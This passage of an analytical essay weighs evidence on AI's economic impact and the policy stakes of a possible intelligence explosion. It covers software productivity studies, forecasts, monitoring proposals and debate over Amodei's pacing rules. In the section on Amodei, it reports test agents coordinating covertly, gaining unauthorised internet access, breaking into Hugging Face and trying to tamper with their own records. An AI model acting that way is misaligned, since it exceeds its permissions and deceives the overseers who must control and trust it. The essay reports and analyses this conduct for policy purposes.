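Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work people still do at the later stages, especially reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. With that elasticity and equal weights, Davidson's formula implies that unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 26%. The estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed, with little direct evidence, for tasks across the economy. But it describes one industry over a few years, and firms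 may find better substitutes for human effort as they reorganise.

The amount of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code probably replaces code that people would have written themselves.

Extra releases are useful only if people use them. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found many more new apps in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a smaller increase on Google Play, and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. MIT Sloan summarises the result as more releases without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

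The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which may save them money. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI.

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even if every extra software release were as valuable as the old ones, 30% more software would raise total output by only about 0.6%, spread over several years. Weak productivity growth is therefore no evidence that AI has failed to help programmers. AI would have to raise output in many other industries before the effect became easy to see in national figures.

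### A company that set out to double its output

One software company shows how a firm can try to get around the bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

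The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the company gave the order. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After comparing developers only with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two other methods give an average effect of only about 14–18%, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

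The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features rose faster than the number of pull requests, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review was the bottleneck. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so it kept up mainly by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

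Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure misses faults that appear later and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the additional code. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because this company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending. Its bill for one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

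The doubling also fits the much smaller rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found. In their data, pull requests rose 2.5-fold, more than at this company, but most of the gain disappeared at later stages.

The gains were also larger in newer projects. AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. Factories showed a similar pattern when they adopted electricity. However, the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so their age may not be the cause.

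### Which explanation fits best?

If adoption takes time, firms should benefit more the longer they use AI. The estimated effect on the company's developers did grow, from 1.5 times after three months to almost twice after nine. The light use that executives report and the productivity J-curve are also consistent with this explanation. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity in three years. They expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three, or just under 0.5% a year.

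AI's uneven abilities would explain why output rises so much less than the amount of code. AI can write a program, but people still have to decide whether to trust it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, gains followed the launch of major new models, which suggests that better AI matters as well as longer experience with it. The researchers could not separate the two effects, because the company's developers were also using AI more as each new model arrived.

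Statistical delays explain less of the gap. Releases and app downloads are direct counts, and McKinsey asked organisations about their own profits, so neither result depends on national accounts. Official figures may still miss some benefits, such as software that firms build for themselves.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
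|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes time | Profits rise first at firms that have used AI longest, even between new models | Long-standing users gain no more than new ones |
| Abilities are uneven | Output jumps in a field soon after AI learns to do its slowest step | Output stays flat where AI can do every step |
| Statistics lag | Revisions raise past productivity growth, and direct measures of output rise before official ones | Revised figures and direct measures both stay flat |

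The time firms need to adapt and AI's uneven abilities probably both limit its economic effect, and the relative importance of each affects how fast any future acceleration could be. Firms may need years to reorganise, but a new model that reviews code reliably could remove a bottleneck at thousands of them within months. Something else would then become the bottleneck, perhaps the limited time customers have for new apps.

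### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

In April 2025, Erdil told Patel that AI would be able to do everything people do remotely by around 2045. Besiroglu suggested shortening that timeline by five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041.

They reasoned partly from how often AI had gained a major new ability, such as playing complex games, using language or solving abstract problems. Over ten years, it had gained one about every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. Besiroglu suggested that AI might still need to work coherently over long periods, act independently, and understand images and sound as well as people do. Gaining all three abilities at the old pace would take until about 2034. But he thought computing power could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold, which would be enough for about one more ability.

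It is too early to score the forecast for 2045. But METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is a reason to doubt that new abilities will keep arriving in step with computing power. In November 2026, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years. He could believe that and still expect full automation of remote work around 2045, so it is unclear from this estimate whether he has changed his date.

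Erdil also thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. He did not say how reliably, so whether he was right depends on whether one successful booking is enough or the system must be safe to trust with a customer's money. He considered the test unimportant because even travel agents spend most of their time on other tasks. Both software studies support his wider point that automating one part of a job may do little for the whole job.

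As a harder test, Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI finished an unfamiliar video game released after its training ended, with no online guides to learn from. He wanted evidence of long, independent work across many settings, which later progress in mathematics and coding does not provide.

His other sign was OpenAI reaching about $500 billion in annual revenue, and it is still far below that. He put the chance of it reaching $100 billion at perhaps 40% and said that would not change his view much. But if OpenAI kept growing three- to fourfold a year, as Todd found it had been doing, its revenue would go from $100 billion to $500 billion in 14 to 18 months.

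Erdil pointed out that people already spend trillions of dollars on oil, so high revenue alone does not show that a product will transform the economy. The source of the revenue would also matter. If most of the $500 billion came from software companies, it would show that AI had become extremely valuable for programming, but the same amount from hospitals, builders and manufacturers would be much better evidence of the broad automation that Besiroglu and Erdil expect to drive growth.

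## What does the choice between the two views change for risk and policy?

The dispute over what drives growth affects how much warning society can expect, who gains power, what officials should monitor and which rules could work. A government that judged AI progress by sales to hospitals, builders and manufacturers would notice broad automation as it spread, but it might miss a software-only explosion, which could run for months inside one company, on chips the company already owned, before anyone outside used the new systems.

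### How much warning would society get?

In September 2026 Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 other researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Davidson, Eth and Korinek also contributed to the paper, so it is not an independent check on their models.

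The scenario begins when AI systems can do AI research as well as top experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

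They then ask how quickly progress would accelerate if these researchers had enough computing power and data. They average earlier estimates for three fields of AI to get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The table applies their equation to the question of warning.

| Pace of AI progress compared with today | Months after AI takes over all AI research |
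|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 |
| 10 times | 17 |
| 100 times | 19 |

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. A government that began drafting a law at that point would have only two months before the pace rose another tenfold.

The calculation shows what an explosion might look like but doesn't estimate how likely one is. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1. Chan and colleagues also say they lack both data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate and direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow the process. They do not think AI has yet sped up research enough to trigger an explosion, though they believe the newest systems are getting close.

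The table also starts only when AI does 100% of the research. AI's share would rise before then, so governments could have earlier warning if companies reported it.

Growth through many sectors would be much easier to see, because companies would have to spend years ordering robots, opening mines, and building power stations and chip factories. But seeing it early does not guarantee plenty of time later. In Forethought's gradual scenario, a full-stack explosion starts slowly but eventually doubles AI capability in months or less. Forethought notes that people have done little strategic thinking about scenarios where greatly superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial expansion.

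### Who would gain power?

Whoever owns an input that the feedback loop requires can bargain over it. Forethought uses this idea to compare the three types of explosion.

| Type of explosion | Who controls it | Countries most likely to take part | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
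| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the firms that supply the chip industry | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Lower |
| Full-stack | All of these, and owners of mines, construction firms and energy supplies | The same countries, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

ASML makes the machines that print chips. It could hold up an entire full-stack explosion by refusing to deliver them, but in a software-only explosion the leading AI company would need nothing more from ASML.

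A software-only explosion could also make a small lead decisive. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its closest rival and then starts to progress ten times as fast, while the rival keeps its old pace. Four months later, the leader is ahead by 40 months of progress at the old pace. The rival might catch up by copying methods or stealing the model, and Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve some checks on power. They also worry that a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to threaten or attack its rival before anyone has such a lead.

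A full-stack explosion would spread power among more owners, but not necessarily among the public. Chan and colleagues point out that a ruler who automates important state functions needs the cooperation of fewer people. That danger comes from using AI widely, so it does not depend on a software-only explosion. Forethought expects a full-stack explosion to favour countries that can expand industry quickly and have permissive rules, which may help authoritarian states. A full-stack explosion might therefore appeal more to someone who fears concentrated corporate power than to someone who fears authoritarian governments.

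### What should governments monitor?

AI companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, so outsiders could miss the start of a software-only explosion. Chan and colleagues write that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify which figures companies must report. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors on:

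- the share of research contributions that come from AI, and the pace of improvement in algorithms
- how research spending divides among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers
- where companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong

Researchers need to know how spending is divided so they can estimate *r* and find out whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an acceleration.

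Simpler figures, such as a high share of AI-written code, are consistent with opposite views of today's AI-assisted research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says some observers see this research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is as ordinary as the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

Voluntary access has limits too. METR could study Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic kept the most informative evidence out of the published assessment. A legal duty to report to a regulator could let someone other than METR check the reasoning while still protecting commercial secrets.

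Officials can track broad automation by measuring chip production, electricity supply, the price and number of robots, and the share of firms that have reorganised their work around AI. They can collect most of these figures without access to an AI laboratory, but would learn little from them about a new training method. They would also learn little about how soon robots could run a chip factory from a report that AI does 90% of a company's research.

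### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI models, partly on the grounds that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributed this mainly to AI helping to build its successors. METR's later assessment of Anthropic supports the direction of this claim.

His other reason was a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity test and told them to work separately. According to Chan and colleagues, agents in the group coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing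 equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also wants to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

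His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A separate rule would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not specify those levels.

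Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. The company had just sold shares to the public, and a slowdown that bound every leading company would help protect its position. But it accepted both measures without waiting for its rivals.

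A waiting period matters most when the feedback loop is fastest. If a new generation takes 90 days to train, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%. If better software cuts training to nine days, the same wait makes the cycle about two and a half times as long. These figures overstate the delay somewhat, because the older model can keep working during the wait. The wait also prevents the time between generations from shrinking towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies such shrinking as a condition for growth to reach infinity in finite time. However, a wait does not limit how much better each new model can be.

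Critics think the 14-day delay is far too short. The mathematician Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he raised the slower speed to 85 after reading about the 14-day delay. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. The 14-day waits under Anthropic's own rule would then add up to only 12 weeks, while the waits of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed law could add up to between a year and a year and a half, which is roughly the extra time Amodei wants.

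Other critics reject the approach itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in its effort to get competitors to match them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a halt is infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

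None of these waiting periods would have much effect on growth driven by factories and robots. Ninety days is short compared with the years it takes to build a chip factory, and much of the expansion would happen at companies that don't train AI models.

### Is the explosion debate the wrong one?

Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November 2026 that people should spend less time debating an intelligence explosion. If one is possible, he thinks it will happen, and that slowing AI progress by half would only delay it from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks preventing it would require a complete halt. Smith considers a halt impossible because, as Vinge argued in 1993, automation brings such large economic and military advantages that if one country forbids it, another will go ahead. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as progress becomes superexponential.

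Smith's other argument is that society would face superhuman systems even without an intelligence explosion. He notes that nobody counts AI's rapid improvement in mathematics since 2023 as an explosion, yet at the current steady rate he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

This is a good reason not to make safety policy depend on proof that an explosion is coming, but a weaker reason to dismiss a delay of two to five years. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up. If a safeguard takes three years and dangerous systems are two years away, halving the pace would put the safeguard in place a year before they arrive instead of a year after.

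Speed also affects how many problems arrive together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, suggests that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. AI systems seizing control is only one of the challenges it considers. Lawmakers would have time to learn from each of ten disruptive inventions if they arrived over thirty years, but not if they all arrived in one year.

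Smith also assumes that a slowdown would happen before the threshold. But a rule about how soon companies may use each new model would still apply afterward, when acceleration would otherwise leave safety research behind. His objection about rivals is harder to answer, because one developer that ignores the rule could still set off an explosion. The rule therefore needs inspections and, eventually, international agreement. Early detection would also help governments respond to violations.

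### Dangers that don't need an explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view further from the explosion hypothesis in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adopt it. They recommend resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails, than restrict who may build powerful AI. They warn that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

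Their view of how AI spreads fits the evidence from factories and from today's firms. But criminals and badly controlled AI agents can do harm without first reorganising a hospital or winning customers. The attack on Hugging Face happened when American productivity was growing by only about 2% a year. In an earlier post on Noahpinion, Smith observed that most people used AI daily yet lived much as before. In such an economy, a system that is outstanding at breaking into computers could cause a disaster even if it didn't help builders or nurses at all.

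The bottlenecks that slow economic growth can make this worse, because defences also depend on inputs other than AI. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. In cyber security, defenders can use AI as quickly as attackers, but an organisation may still take weeks to approve and install a fix. Someone who accepts the critics' point about scarce inputs therefore has a reason to worry more about some dangers, even if they expect slower growth.

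### Measures that make sense under both views

The table compares what several measures would achieve on each path.

| Measure | If software improves itself quickly | If growth comes through many sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Could provide the only early warning | Show what AI can do, but not how far robots and factories have spread |
| Tracking chips, electricity and robots | Shows who could run the most AI researchers | Could give years of warning |
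| Waiting periods for new models | Slow the loop most when it is fastest | Have little effect |
| Stronger cyber defences and vaccine production | Must exist before the acceleration | Can expand along with the economy |
| Legal limits on how governments use AI | Reduce the danger from one dominant user | Protect the public as officials automate more work |

Evaluators, incident reports and better security make sense under both views, since AI agents have already broken out of a test. So do vaccine factories and emergency plans, which would also help in an ordinary pandemic or cyber attack. Experiments on how far AI researchers can replace computing power would also be worth funding, because governments could learn which path is more likely before committing to expensive rules.

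Strict speed limits are harder to justify under both views. If no explosion is coming, they delay medicines and other benefits, and a government could misuse them. Chan and colleagues give the example of an official who slows research at every company except a favoured one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a ban on more capable AI if the danger turned out to be small, but it might protect too little if the danger were large.

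Governments could reduce these downsides by passing a law now whose strictest parts take effect only when warning signs appear, such as AI doing most of a company's research while progress speeds up without more chips. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Evaluators would have to be inside the companies before the strictest rules take effect, since a company close to triggering them would have a strong reason to understate these signs.
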